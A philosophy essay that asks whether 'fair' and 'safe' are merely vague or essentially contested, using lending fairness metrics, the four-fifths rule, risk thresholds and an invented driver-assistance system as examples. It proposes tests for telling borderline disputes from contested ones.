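Supervaluationists can therefore represent the conflict well, and can even say that "both programs are fair" is superfalse, but they cannot tell the lender which program to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related worry about whether supervaluationists are being honest. They say that there is a day on which each of us stopped being a child, and then add that there is no sharp threshold. This is merely odd for heaps and children, because we rarely need to know the exact cutoff. But borrowers learn very little from a lender who tells the public that some program is fair and then adds that no particular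 program is.

According to *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness*, the theory also assumes that a vague word does not select any of its precisifications and that "all precisifications are equally good". This is plausible for cut-offs of 179 cm and 180 cm. But the analyst who favours E thinks that C is a worse account of fairness, and perhaps an unacceptable one. If C is inadmissible and no other reading counts against the equal-error program, that program is supertruly fair. So anyone who counts both C and E as admissible has already rejected that analyst's view.

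Whether a program is supertruly unfair depends on which readings are on the list. Hedden's coin program fails both C and E, so it would be supertruly unfair if they were the only readings, yet Hedden considers it perfectly fair. To accommodate that view, we would have to add calibration to the list, and a defender of E would want a reason for adding it.

Supervaluationists can allow "admissible" to be vague too, so that some cut-offs for "tall" are borderline admissible. But C is a doubtful reading of "fair" for a different reason. Its critics argue that it ignores a good borrower's complaint about being wrongly refused.

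The theory may also imply the wrong advice for the analysts. People who learn that they are arguing about a borderline case, such as whether the ferry is seaworthy, should stop believing either answer. But if both analysts became agnostic about fairness, the lender would still have to run one of the programs, and the borrowers it refused could still ask for a reason.

### Nested and crossing precisifications

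Two precisifications of "tall" are nested, because everyone who counts as tall with a cut-off of 185 cm also counts as tall with a cut-off of 180 cm. C and E also differ from "tall" in this respect. Neither is nested within the other, because the equal-PPV program is fair only on C and the equal-error program is fair only on E.

People who use nested precisifications still agree about a great deal. Someone who prefers a cutoff of 185 cm for "tall" and someone who prefers 180 cm will always agree about which of two people is the better candidate for being tall. They can also turn a borderline case into a clear one by imagining the person a few centimetres taller. If they need a compromise, they can set the cutoff at 182 or 183 cm.

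Raising the second group's false positive rate from 5% to 20% makes the program fairer by one analyst's reading and less fair by the other's. The lender could choose an intermediate program, but each analyst would consider it partly unfair, and they would probably disagree about which one was the best compromise.

There is a strong objection in the philosophy of language to using the way a term's precisifications relate to each other as a test of whether the term is contested or only vague. On that test, "fair" would be contested because its precisifications cross, and "tall" would be only vague because its precisifications are nested.

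### Vagueness about combinations

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Pelletier recounts William Alston's example of the word "religion". We apply the word by several criteria. Something that meets all of them is a religion, and something that meets none is not. If something meets a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply.

Suppose the criteria for "religion" are belief in gods, regular worship, a moral code and an organised community. One group worships gods but has no moral code and hardly any organisation. Another has a strict moral code and a close community but no gods or worship. We could make "religion" precise by requiring gods and worship, which would include only the first group, or by requiring a moral code and a community, which would include only the second. These precisifications cross, yet the example seems to require only that the word's ordinary meaning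 leave open which combinations of criteria are enough.

"Fair" could be vague in just this way. A program that predicts perfectly meets both C and E, so it is clearly fair by those criteria, while one that badly fails both is clearly unfair. A program that meets only one is a borderline case.

Other work on vagueness in ethics supports the objection. Dougherty distinguishes vagueness about a threshold, such as how many strangers' lives you may give up to save your friend, from vagueness about a cluster of features. For example, perhaps a morally responsible person is rational, self-governing and able to act for moral reasons, and someone with only two of these features is a borderline case. *Moral Vagueness*, by Cristian Constantinescu, describes borderline cases in general as ones where the criteria for a word seem to support opposite verdicts. This description fits both programs in the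 table.

A defender of the contested diagnosis might reply that many religions meet all of Alston's criteria, whereas no imperfect but useful program can meet both C and E when base rates differ. This difference is important in practice because a lender cannot escape the middle region by trying harder, so the dispute is likely to keep coming back. But the difference concerns how many clear cases are available, not what people are doing when they argue about the others, and a word would not become contested just because it had no clear cases left.

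A better reply is to ask why people prefer one combination to another. A researcher counting religions for a survey can choose either definition and state it in a footnote. A court deciding which groups deserve a tax exemption for religion cannot do this as easily, because each group may argue that the other definition misunderstands what makes religion worth supporting. "Religion" then looks contested too, much as "painful" may be in a hospital short of painkillers. A word can therefore be vague in Alston's sense and also contested, and the reasons people give for their combinations are better evidence of a contest than the fact that the combinations cross.

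A dispute can be about more than a cut-off even when the precisifications are nested. Someone who thinks you may save your friend instead of thirteen strangers and someone who thinks you may not do so even at the expense of two are choosing points on the same scale, but they may also have quite different views about friendship and impartiality. So nesting does not show that a word is only vague. Crossing shows that moving a single cut-off will not satisfy everybody, but it does not show that the word is contested.

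### The four-fifths rule

Ordinary vagueness remains even after people agree on a metric, because they still have to set a tolerance. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) accordingly separates a fairness criterion, such as equality between groups, from a measure of how far a system departs from it.

The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule in American employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) explains that, under this rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Suppose a program screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for job interviews and selects 500 of the men. It passes if it selects 400 women, a ratio of 0.80, but fails if it selects 395, a ratio of 0.79.

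It is hard to believe that five interviews mark the boundary between fair and unfair. The rule is a typical precisification, and a limit of 0.79 or 0.81 would have worked about as well. Readings C and E need similar limits, for instance to decide whether PPVs of 80% and 79% are close enough to count as equal.

A precise limit can also mislead people about what an adjustment will achieve. Narla tested software that changes a program's decision thresholds to make its results more equal. The software widened the gap in selection rates in three of the four cases where the gap had been less than five percentage points. An employer at 0.79 therefore cannot assume that a technical fix will bring it safely above the limit.

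People who agree that selection rates should be equal still have to choose a metric as well as a cut-off. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that an ideal of fairness does not fully determine a metric, and that two metrics based on the same ideal can give different verdicts. Besides the ratio of 0.8, Narla uses a research convention that treats a gap below ten percentage points as broadly acceptable. If an employer selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the gap is only eight points but the ratio is 0.6, so the employer passes the gap test and fails the ratio test. With rates of 90% and 75%, the gap is 15 points and the ratio is about 0.83, so the results are reversed. The tests disagree in these cases even though both measure equality of selection rates. Some people may choose between them for moral reasons, but others may just want whichever is easier to use.

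A current legal dispute about adverse impact is of a different kind. In October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination law, submitted a rule for review that would withdraw its interpretive guidelines on selecting employees. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the withdrawal would probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. This would not by itself end adverse impact claims, because they arise under the Civil Rights Act.

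In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are inconsistent with the Act. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), the department would treat unequal results as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. Supporters of the older approach think a practice can be unlawful without any such intention. A different ratio could not settle that disagreement, because the administration does not object to the exact value of 0.80.

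### Combining the readings

If several readings of "fair" are admissible, we might hope to combine their verdicts. The theory of judgment aggregation deals with this problem for groups of people, such as judges who must combine their opinions into a single ruling. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) apply this theory to vague words. They call each way of assigning truth values a "perspective" and ask how truth on each perspective could determine what is true overall.

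Majority voting can produce contradictions, even though it is the obvious method. We can see this by separating the three rates and adding the program that flags 125 people in the first group, 100 of whom default.

| | Fair if PPVs are equal | Fair if FPRs are equal | Fair if FNRs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-PPV program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal-error program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program with 125 flags in the first group | Yes | Yes | No |

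Each of the three programs is fair on two of the three readings, but on every reading one of them is unfair. If we go by the majority of readings, we would have to say that each program is fair and that they are not all fair.

List and colleagues consider five conditions that a better method might meet:

- It works for any combination of perspectives, as long as each perspective is logically consistent and decides every sentence.
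- Whatever follows from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
- If the perspectives agree about everything, their shared verdict stands.
- Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on what each perspective makes of that sentence.
- Every perspective can make a difference in at least some circumstances.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets all five conditions. The fourth condition lets us ask which sets of perspectives are enough to make a sentence true. Suppose one set is enough to make P true and another is enough to make Q true. Then "P and Q" must be true, because it follows from P and Q. But only the perspectives in both sets are certain to support "P and Q", so their overlap must be enough. Repeating this step gives us a smallest set whose agreement is always required. Since every perspective must be able to matter, that set has to include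 them all. A sentence is therefore true overall only if it is true on every perspective.

The drawback is that many sentences have no truth value. If we also require every sentence to be either true or false, and never both, no method meets the conditions. We can drop the last of those conditions and satisfy the rest, but then a single perspective determines every verdict. List and colleagues compare this to epistemicism, on which one precisification is correct even if nobody knows which. The theorem implies that there is a privileged perspective without identifying it. The lender's analysts would therefore have to let one reading prevail if they wanted a complete set of verdicts under the other conditions, and they would still have to argue about whether it should be C or E.

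Giving up a different condition leads to a similar problem. One method takes the sentences in a fixed order and follows the majority, except where earlier verdicts imply an answer. Suppose we start with "all three programs are fair", which is false on every reading, and reject it. We then accept the first program and the second, so we must reject the third. If we had considered the third program earlier, we would have rejected one of the others. The result now depends on the order, as it depended on the weight *w* in the degree theory, and the analysts have no reason to agree on an order.

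Majority voting works better for an ordinary cut-off. Suppose three officials accept gaps of up to one, two and three percentage points. A majority will accept a gap of 1.5 points and reject one of 2.5, as the middle official does. If we vote only on particular gaps and use logic to derive the verdicts on compound sentences, the result will always match the middle official's view. If we do the same with the three programs, we conclude that all of them are fair, which no reading supports. List and colleagues suggest that a single vague word such as "bald" may have this orderly structure, but see no reason to expect it when perspectives differ in more complicated ways.

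Their framework covers much more than vagueness. Their examples include a 19th-century New York court case about whether whale oil was a kind of fish oil, which they treat as ambiguity, and a moral dilemma on which rival theories of right and wrong disagree. They deliberately leave open whether two perspectives are different judgements about the truth or different standards for deciding what is true.

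This neutrality weakens an argument on each side. We cannot show that "fair" is merely vague by modelling C and E as precisifications, because the same model applies to an ambiguous word and to a clash between moral theories. We also cannot show that "fair" is contested by claiming that theories of vagueness have no place for its rival readings, since supervaluationism can treat them as precisifications. The theories can describe how the readings conflict, but a reason to prefer one reading has to come from an argument about what the lender owes its borrowers. Someone could still use "vague" for every word whose admissible readings disagree. "Fair" would then be vague, but so would "right" in a dispute between moral theories, and we could no longer tell from the label whether the parties need a cut-off or a moral argument.

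## How to tell a borderline dispute from a contested one

People who need a cut-off usually argue differently from people who need a moral argument. How heated the argument gets is a poor guide. Jeremy Waldron has complained that law reviews use "essentially contested" to mean "very hotly contested, with no resolution in sight", and Väyrynen, who reports the complaint, considers the temperature of a dispute irrelevant. Five questions are more useful:

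1. Are people disagreeing about the edge of a word, or about how to draw its boundary in the first place?
2. Would they accept a coin toss?
3. Does each side think the other is mistaken?
4. Would the dispute end if they used separate words?
5. Would more facts settle it?

Each question gives the wrong result in some cases, so it is safer to ask several.

### The edge or the whole circle

The comparison of a vague word to a circle with a fuzzy edge comes from Waldron's *Vagueness in law and language* (1994). Pennanen considers a disagreement about how to draw the circle more fundamental than one about its edge. Officials who argue about whether a two-point gap in error rates is small enough agree that a gap of zero is small enough and a gap of fifty points is not. But of the two analysts, one considers the equal-PPV program a good example of fair lending and the other considers it a good example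 of unfair lending.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar contrast in *Law's Empire* (1986), between borderline cases and pivotal ones. Suppose critics agree that painting and sculpture are art, and agree on how photography resembles and differs from them, but still argue about whether photography is art. Photography is then a borderline case, and they may as well draw the line wherever is convenient. It is a pivotal case if one group thinks photography is a central example of art and the other thinks it has nothing to do with the aims of art, because the answer then depends on what makes anything art.

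A dispute over a borderline case can still be about principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 case about a law against using a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, and the appeal court disagreed. A chicken coop on wheels is surely a borderline vehicle. But the courts seem to have disagreed about how to reconcile the principle that a law should punish people only if it does so unequivocally with the principle that judges should pursue Parliament's purpose, which here included protecting the roads, so neither court could have defended its decision as an arbitrary choice of where to draw the line.

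People can also disagree about central cases without having rival standards to defend. In Pennanen's example, someone who learned the word "animal" on hunting trips will have different central cases in mind from someone who learned it at the zoo. Waldron thinks that when a word is vague, people are often unsure which cases are borderline. So two people may disagree about whether a case is central just because it is unclear where the borderline cases begin.

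### Would a coin toss do?

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang imagines that Jack has to sort things into two piles by whether a description is true of them. Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair and sees that Herbert is a borderline case of "bald". The rules require Jack to choose a pile anyway, so he might as well toss a coin. The toss leaves nothing to argue about, even though it does not reveal whether Herbert is bald, since that question has no definite answer.

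Suppose Jack has to sort the claim that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo into a "true" or "false" pile. If he tosses a coin and puts the claim in the "true" pile, we can still ask whether it belongs there. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder" and concludes that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. High stakes don't explain the remainder, because it also arises when the answer hardly matters. In Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a teacher arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's, and the question of which is more beautiful remains open.

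Chang considers the objection that a word might be both vague and essentially contested in Gallie's sense, so people could have good reason to argue about its borderline cases. Chang replies that anyone who makes this objection needs a new theory of vagueness, because every theory that explains vagueness as unsettled meaning lets us resolve borderline cases arbitrarily. Chang later adds that the new theory would have little to explain, because making the word more precise would only bring us back to the question we started with.

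Another objection is that different ways of weighting the parts of creativity are just different precisifications of "creative". Chang answers that this similarity in structure does not make the choice of weights arbitrary. Whether originality matters more than clarity in a philosopher is as serious a question as which of two philosophers is more talented. The same could be said of the weight *w* that the analysts would have to give equally reliable flags. But Chang accepts that some questions about what counts, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime is part of creativity, are only semantic, and that people could settle them by stipulation. A sceptic could say that whether error rates count towards being "fair" is also only semantic, but would then have to explain why good borrowers who were wrongly refused should accept the stipulation.

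Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues instead that a comparison is vague when it is unsettled how much each factor counts. For example, there is no definite answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, because size, technical achievement and importance in the landscape have no settled weights. He thinks that giving them different weights makes the comparison precise in different ways.

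The argument is easiest to follow with two careers, one adventurous and one secure. The secure career is clearly better if it pays a very high salary and clearly worse if it pays a very low one.

1. Suppose that for some salaries in the middle, the secure job is definitely not better, not worse and not equally good.
2. We would expect the limits of this middle range to be vague. Near the upper limit, the secure job would definitely not be worse, and it would be unclear whether it was better.
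3. But a job with that advantage must simply be better. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
4. So the limit cannot be vague, and at some exact salary the job must suddenly become better.

Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole middle range is vague.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts a counterexample to the collapsing principle from the philosopher Luke Elson. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. France is borderline large. It has an advantage over Ireland, which is not large, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. That can be true only if France is definitely large. By the same reasoning, France is definitely worse than China, which is large, so France is definitely not large. France cannot be both, so the principle is false. The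 conclusion that incommensurability is vagueness may still be true, and Elson defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Broome's newer argument is about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe journey in order to stay, and the next day chooses a more dangerous journey over staying. Each choice seems acceptable, but he ends up with a worse journey than the one he turned down. If the comparison is vague, we can explain what went wrong. However we make the comparison precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey, so at least one choice was a mistake. If the options were definitely neither better nor worse than each other, both choices would have been permissible.

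A lender could make the same mistake by tossing a coin every year. It might choose the equal-PPV program over the equal-error program one year, then replace it the next year with an equal-error program that makes more mistakes in both groups than the one it rejected. So even if Broome is right, the lender should not toss a new coin each year.

Broome leaves open whether a coin toss is the right response to this kind of vagueness. Suppose it is indeterminate which of two people is the greater Australian, and only one can have a suburb named after them. Perhaps we should toss a coin, and perhaps we should do something else. The coin test can therefore show that people need to argue about a case, but we can't use it to refute someone who uses "vague" as broadly as Broome does.

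The test can also mislead us in simpler ways. If bald people paid less tax, Herbert would refuse a coin toss over whether he is bald, although he would still be a borderline case. People also sometimes accept a toss for moral reasons, as when two patients have equal claims to one kidney. It helps to ask whether a coin could settle which program is *fairer*, rather than which one to use, and to ask before anyone knows whom the answer will benefit.

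### Is the other side mistaken?

One way to tell a borderline dispute from a contested one is to ask people whether someone who chose differently has made a mistake. If Jill puts Herbert in the "not bald" pile and Jack puts him in the "bald" pile, Chang says they have "no real disagreement", because either could have made the other's choice without misusing the word or overlooking a fact. If they disagree about Mozart, however, each can offer arguments that the other has to answer. An official who prefers a tolerance of two points probably wouldn't think a colleague who prefers three is mistaken, but the analysts would think that of each other.

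We can also test for a borderline case by asking just one person. Chang observes that people willing to call Herbert bald are also willing to call him not bald. Similarly, an analyst who could just as easily call the equal-PPV program fair or unfair would be treating it as a borderline case.

Epistemicists are an exception, because they think either Jack or Jill is wrong, even if nobody can know which. Stubborn people are another, since two friends may each insist that the other is wrong about whether a teal shirt is blue or green. But the parties to a contested dispute may be tolerant. Gallie expected them to appreciate each other's standards, and an analyst can consider a colleague's view reasonable but mistaken. So we should ask whether the colleague is right, not whether the colleague is entitled to the view.

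### Separate words

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute is whether it disappears when people clarify their language. Suppose one person says that cats make good pets and another, who counts tigers as cats, disagrees. They will probably stop arguing once they use the separate words "house cat" and "feline". Pennanen contrasts this with a dispute about whether principles of social justice should apply universally or more locally, where naming each version may help very little.

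We can call a program "fair-1" if its PPVs are equal and "fair-2" if its error rates are equal. The analysts still disagree after this change, just as they did after a ban on the word "fair", because the lender still has to choose a program.

The test does not distinguish a vague word from an ambiguous one. "At least 180 cm" and "at least 182 cm" can end an argument about who is tall, just as "river bank" can end one about banks. A dispute may also continue because someone has something to gain. Herbert and the tax office would go on arguing about his tax after they had distinguished "bald-1" from "bald-2". We could check for this by changing who benefits. If the law started to tax bald people more heavily, Herbert would probably change his definition, whereas an analyst committed to equal error rates should still want them even when they cost the analyst money.

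### More facts

More information can end a dispute in which people agree about the standard. *Ambiguously Stung* (2002) gives the example of two lawyers who agree that a rule is valid if the state legislature enacted it, but disagree about whether the legislature did, which they could look up. Dworkin distinguished this kind of dispute from a deeper one.

If a dispute continues when everyone has the facts, ignorance alone doesn't explain it, but the dispute could be either borderline or contested. Jack knew everything about Herbert's hair and still had no answer, and the analysts still disagree after reading the same table.

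It can be hard to know when we have all the facts. Chang points out that we have a good idea which facts are relevant to baldness, but that it is unclear which are relevant to a moral comparison. One analyst may think a group's history of discrimination matters, while another thinks only its current risk of default does. Each could then accuse the other of getting the facts wrong.

Facts can also end a contested dispute without showing which side is right, as when Gallie's wavering supporter changed sides after watching a rival team. If the analysts learn that many refused borrowers turn to lenders who charge ruinous interest, the analyst who favours equal PPVs may decide that wrongful refusals are worse than they seemed and join the other side. Someone else could accept the same information and still prefer equal PPVs.

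### Four disputes compared

The table applies the tests to an employer with a selection ratio of 0.79 under the four-fifths rule, the COMPAS dispute, a misunderstanding about the word "bank", and Väyrynen's question about which of two days was more painful.

| | Ratio of 0.79, threshold of 0.80 | COMPAS | "Bank" | "Painful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge or whole circle? | Edge | Whole circle | Two separate circles | Whole circle: how to weight intensity and duration |
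| Would a coin toss do? | Yes, if people choose the threshold before they know their ratios | No | There is no need, as the speaker can explain | Not on Chang's view, though often nobody would mind |
| Is the other side mistaken? | No | Yes, according to each side | No | Often not, but yes in some hospital disputes |
| Do separate words end it? | Yes, unless money depends on it | Only the confusion | Yes | Usually, but not in a hospital short of painkillers |
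| Would more facts settle it? | They might show that the gap is due to chance, but not where the line belongs | They might correct the base rates, but not choose a metric | Yes, facts about what the speaker meant | No |

The tests give fairly clear results for the 0.79 ratio and "bank". The COMPAS dispute looks contested on every test, although some of the people arguing did not make their standards clear.

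"Painful" is harder to classify. If hospital staff disagree about which patients should get scarce painkillers, their dispute may look contested on all five tests, yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not an evaluative word. The tests can therefore show that people are arguing about a standard, but not that the word itself expresses a value. To show that the COMPAS dispute is about values, we still need the moral complaints behind each metric.

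### Which metrics people choose

We might hope to avoid some of this by asking people which fairness metric they prefer. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people without AI expertise about a program that rates people's credit as good or bad. The records covered 1,000 people and 20 features, of which only age and gender were legally protected. Participants chose the features they thought mattered for fairness, ranked them, matched them with metrics and decided how much inequality to accept, explaining their thinking as they went.

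They considered many features besides the legally protected ones and adapted their metrics to the context. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than the ones experts typically use, such as a ratio of 0.80 or a gap of ten percentage points. Some preferred to design their own kind of fairness.

Other researchers have asked about child welfare, crime prediction, health care and scholarships. Luo and colleagues describe a study of software that predicts child maltreatment, in which participants chose among three group metrics and kept the same preference for different protected features. Child welfare and credit may really differ in this respect, or people given a longer list of metrics may make finer distinctions. Luo and colleagues also note that most such studies shield people from the mathematics, which could distort the preferences participants report.

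Different answers could have several causes:

- The threshold is vague. If one participant allows a gap of three points and another allows five, they may simply have drawn the line in different places.
- The participants have different questions in mind. Someone who chooses one metric for age and another for income need not disagree with anybody.
- They are confused. It is easy to mix up the share of flagged people who repay with the share of people who repay but are flagged.
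- They are thinking of themselves. The participants in the credit study represented people whom such a program might rate, and someone with a low income might want the program to treat income groups equally.
- They have rival standards of fairness.

Only the last of these would make "fair" contested, and counting how many people chose each metric cannot distinguish it from the others. Agreement would not prove that "fair" is uncontested, because people may all choose the same metric without having considered the reasons for another.

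### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could give everyone the same decision, such as choosing between the equal-PPV program and the equal-error program, and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What the researchers would do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Explain the rates and check that participants can work out who would be refused | Most disagreement disappears |
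| Missing facts | Tell everyone what happens after a refusal and after a default | Most disagreement disappears |
| Self-interest | Assign participants at random to be borrowers in either group or the lender, then swap their roles | People change their choices when their roles change |
| Vagueness | Ask whether a coin toss could settle which program is fairer, and whether people who chose differently are mistaken | People accept the toss and say that nobody is mistaken |
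| Rival standards | Replace "fair" with "fair-1" and "fair-2", then let participants exchange reasons | People reject the toss, defend the same standard in every role and still disagree |

The study would need ordinary vague cases for comparison. Participants could decide whether 0.79 is close enough to 0.80, or whether a teal square is blue, and in half the sessions a small prize would depend on the answer. If people refuse to settle the teal question by coin toss whenever there is a prize, their refusal to use one for the programs may show only that they care about the outcome.

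Twenty-six people would be too few, because three roles would leave only eight or nine in each, and a few unusual participants could change the result. In-depth interviews would still be useful for finding out which reasons people give before researchers ask about them in a larger study.

One participant may find either program acceptable and be happy to choose between them by coin toss, while another thinks the equal-PPV program wrongs the borrowers it refuses. Averaging their answers would hide this difference, so the researchers should compare participants in pairs. If only one member of a pair would accept the coin toss, that person should have to explain why the other's complaint does not matter.

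## How the distinction applies to "safe"

"Safe" gives rise to both kinds of dispute. People who agree about which harms matter may disagree about how low the risk of those harms must be. That threshold is vague, and a cut-off can settle the dispute. People may also disagree about which harms count, which victims count, and how to add the harms together. A cut-off cannot settle these disputes, because the people involved are measuring different things.

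### How low is low enough?

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives figures for the threshold. The regulator regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as very low. It considers an annual risk above one in 1,000 unacceptable for nearly all workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Between the very low and unacceptable levels, a risk is tolerable if the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

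Each of these figures is one way to make "low enough" precise. HSE calls them guidelines, and few people would think a regulator was wrong to choose one in 900,000 instead of one in a million. The difference between the limits for workers and the public is less arbitrary. The limit for the public is presumably stricter because they have not chosen the risk, so someone who thought choice was irrelevant would have a reason to object to the difference.

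People can also dispute a risk that is below the threshold. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying in a gas accident in Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million. People were still concerned, especially about landlords who endangered their tenants to save the cost of a simple check. They objected to who bore the risk and why, and were not asking for a lower limit, such as one in two million.

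HSE describes three standards that regulators use:

- **Equity.** Everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. If nobody can bring a risk below the limit, it is unacceptable whatever its benefits.
- **Utility.** Regulators compare the benefits of a precaution with its cost.
- **Technology.** Whoever creates a risk must use the best available controls.

Each has drawbacks. Equity can lead to very expensive protection against unlikely events, while utility sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. The technology standard would require furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that produce medicines. HSE therefore combines them, relying mainly on equity for the highest risks and on utility for the rest. But it acknowledges that there is no agreed way to weigh, for instance, the death of a child against that of an elderly person, so two regulators could accept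 all of HSE's limits on risk and still disagree about how to compare such deaths.

### An invented vehicle system

Suppose a country is considering a driver-assistance system for all its cars. The system would cut total road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raise pedestrian deaths from 20 to 25. One official calls the system safer because 40 fewer people would die each year. A colleague says a system is safer only if it makes no exposed group worse off, and that this one would make pedestrians worse off.

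The officials know the same figures, and each thinks the other's rule is wrong. Neither would accept a coin toss to settle which rule is right. Replacing "safer" with "fewer deaths" and "no group worse off" would not end the argument, because the country would still have to decide whether to approve the system. By these tests, their dispute looks like the one between the two analysts.

The analysts, however, could not resolve their conflict by finding a slightly better program, because Chouldechova's equation ruled that out. No such equation links pedestrian deaths to driver deaths, so engineers might design a system that satisfies both officials.

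| Yearly deaths | No system | Original system | Cautious system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Other road users | 80 | 35 | 55 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Fewer deaths in total? | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No group worse off? | | No | Yes | Yes |

If engineers can build the improved system at a reasonable cost, the officials have nothing left to argue about in this case. Their conflict is contingent on what engineers can build and what the country can afford. Some trade-offs may be hard to remove. For example, a car that brakes sharply for pedestrians may be more likely to get hit from behind. But that would be a fact about cars, and better engineering might change it.

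The officials' rules also agree more often than the two fairness metrics do. A system that reduces deaths in at least one group and increases them in none must also reduce total deaths, so it passes both rules. The rules can still rank systems differently. The original system has fewer deaths than the cautious one, but only the cautious one leaves pedestrians no worse off.

The lack of a theorem for "safe" weakens the case for calling it contested but does not defeat it. Gallie's teams only needed different views about whether speed or straightness mattered more, not a proof that nobody could bowl both fastest and straightest. The theorem for "fair" does mean that lenders must keep choosing as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, whereas disputes about "safe" may disappear as designs improve.

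More facts can also remove an apparent conflict. If the original system made the streets so much calmer that people walked 50% further, 25 pedestrian deaths would mean a lower risk per kilometre than 20 did before. The officials would then have to say whether "worse off" refers to the number of deaths or to the risk per kilometre walked.

A sceptic could say that the original system is plainly safer and that the complaint about pedestrians is really about fairness. "Safe" would then be merely vague, and only "fair" would be contested. This is a serious objection, because we do say that a policy is safer overall but unfair to a minority. But "safe" often means safe *for someone*. A pedestrian who asks whether the roads are safer wants to know about the risk to pedestrians of being run over, which the total does not measure.

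The sceptic's reply also works only for disputes about who suffers the harm. If a system halved deaths but doubled permanent brain injuries, people would have to decide how to weigh the deaths against the injuries, even if everyone faced the same risks. "Safe" is therefore multidimensional, much as "painful" is.

Recommendations about real vehicles can leave the choice of standard open. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that experts advising the European Commission recommended that automated vehicles reduce physical harm to people. Both officials could endorse that recommendation. ETSC thought the experts should have taken a stronger stance on the baseline, which raises the further question of what the vehicles should be safer than. An automated car might be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

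### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers also have to decide which harms count. Ladkin discusses the engineer Nancy Leveson's 1995 definition of safety as freedom from accidents or losses. To use it, people must first specify what counts as a loss, such as death, injury, financial cost or damage to nature. Leveson accepts that this is a stipulation, which the science of systems cannot supply. Ladkin adds that people typically agree about it to a considerable extent. Hardly anyone would leave out death, for example. This agreement is a reason not to exaggerate how contested "safe" is.

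Later items on the list leave more room for disagreement. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) asks whether the designers of a bridge should be responsible only for its structural reliability or also for other harmful events. One argument for the wider responsibility is that designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, and one against it is that nobody can predict every use and misuse of a product.

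Leveson also calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions among a system's components. Dobbe and colleagues apply this idea to fairness too, and count people and institutions as components. Suppose a car's camera, brakes and warning sound all work as specified. The driver has come to rely on them and is looking at a phone. When the warning sounds, the driver swerves just as the car brakes, and the car hits a cyclist. An engineer who tested each part separately would have found nothing wrong.

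On Leveson's account, accidents result from inadequate control over how a system's parts behave and interact. Engineers make the system safe by constraining those interactions, for example by making sure that the driver is watching the road.

Emergence alone does not make "safe" vague or contested. The average speed of traffic emerges from the interactions of many drivers, and it has an exact definition. But under the systems view, people can also disagree about where the system ends. If it includes the roads, the extra pedestrian deaths may be a reason to build more crossings and leave the cars alone. The car maker and the city might then blame each other for the same deaths.

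### Safe or working as intended?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI developers often confuse whether a system is safe with whether it meets its intended purpose. A *system requirement* describes what a system should do for the people who want it, while a *safety requirement* limits the harm it may do to its surroundings.

One system requirement for an automated car is to get into the correct lane before a turn. A related safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always reach the correct lane and still cause collisions on the way.

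Khlaaf classifies value alignment, the project of making AI systems' goals and behaviour match human values, as a kind of system requirement. A system with good values would still need a risk assessment, because a system that does what its well-meaning designers intended can still cause harm they did not foresee, and the harm may even come from the intention itself.

Some developers are probably making a plain mistake. If a company shows that its car does what the designers intended and infers that it will not hurt anyone, the inference is bad whatever the company means by "safe". But a researcher might use "safe" as a technical term for "does what its designers intended" and infer nothing further. The researcher and a safety engineer would then be like the lawyer and the statistician, and using separate words would clear up the confusion.

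The researcher and the engineer have a deeper disagreement if it continues after they use a separate word for each meaning of "safe". Suppose they agree that a chatbot follows its developers' intentions and that nobody has assessed its risks. The researcher thinks it is ready for release because the main danger from AI is a system with goals of its own. The engineer thinks it is not ready because harm usually comes from what developers intended or overlooked. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence from a few years of accidents might settle that part.

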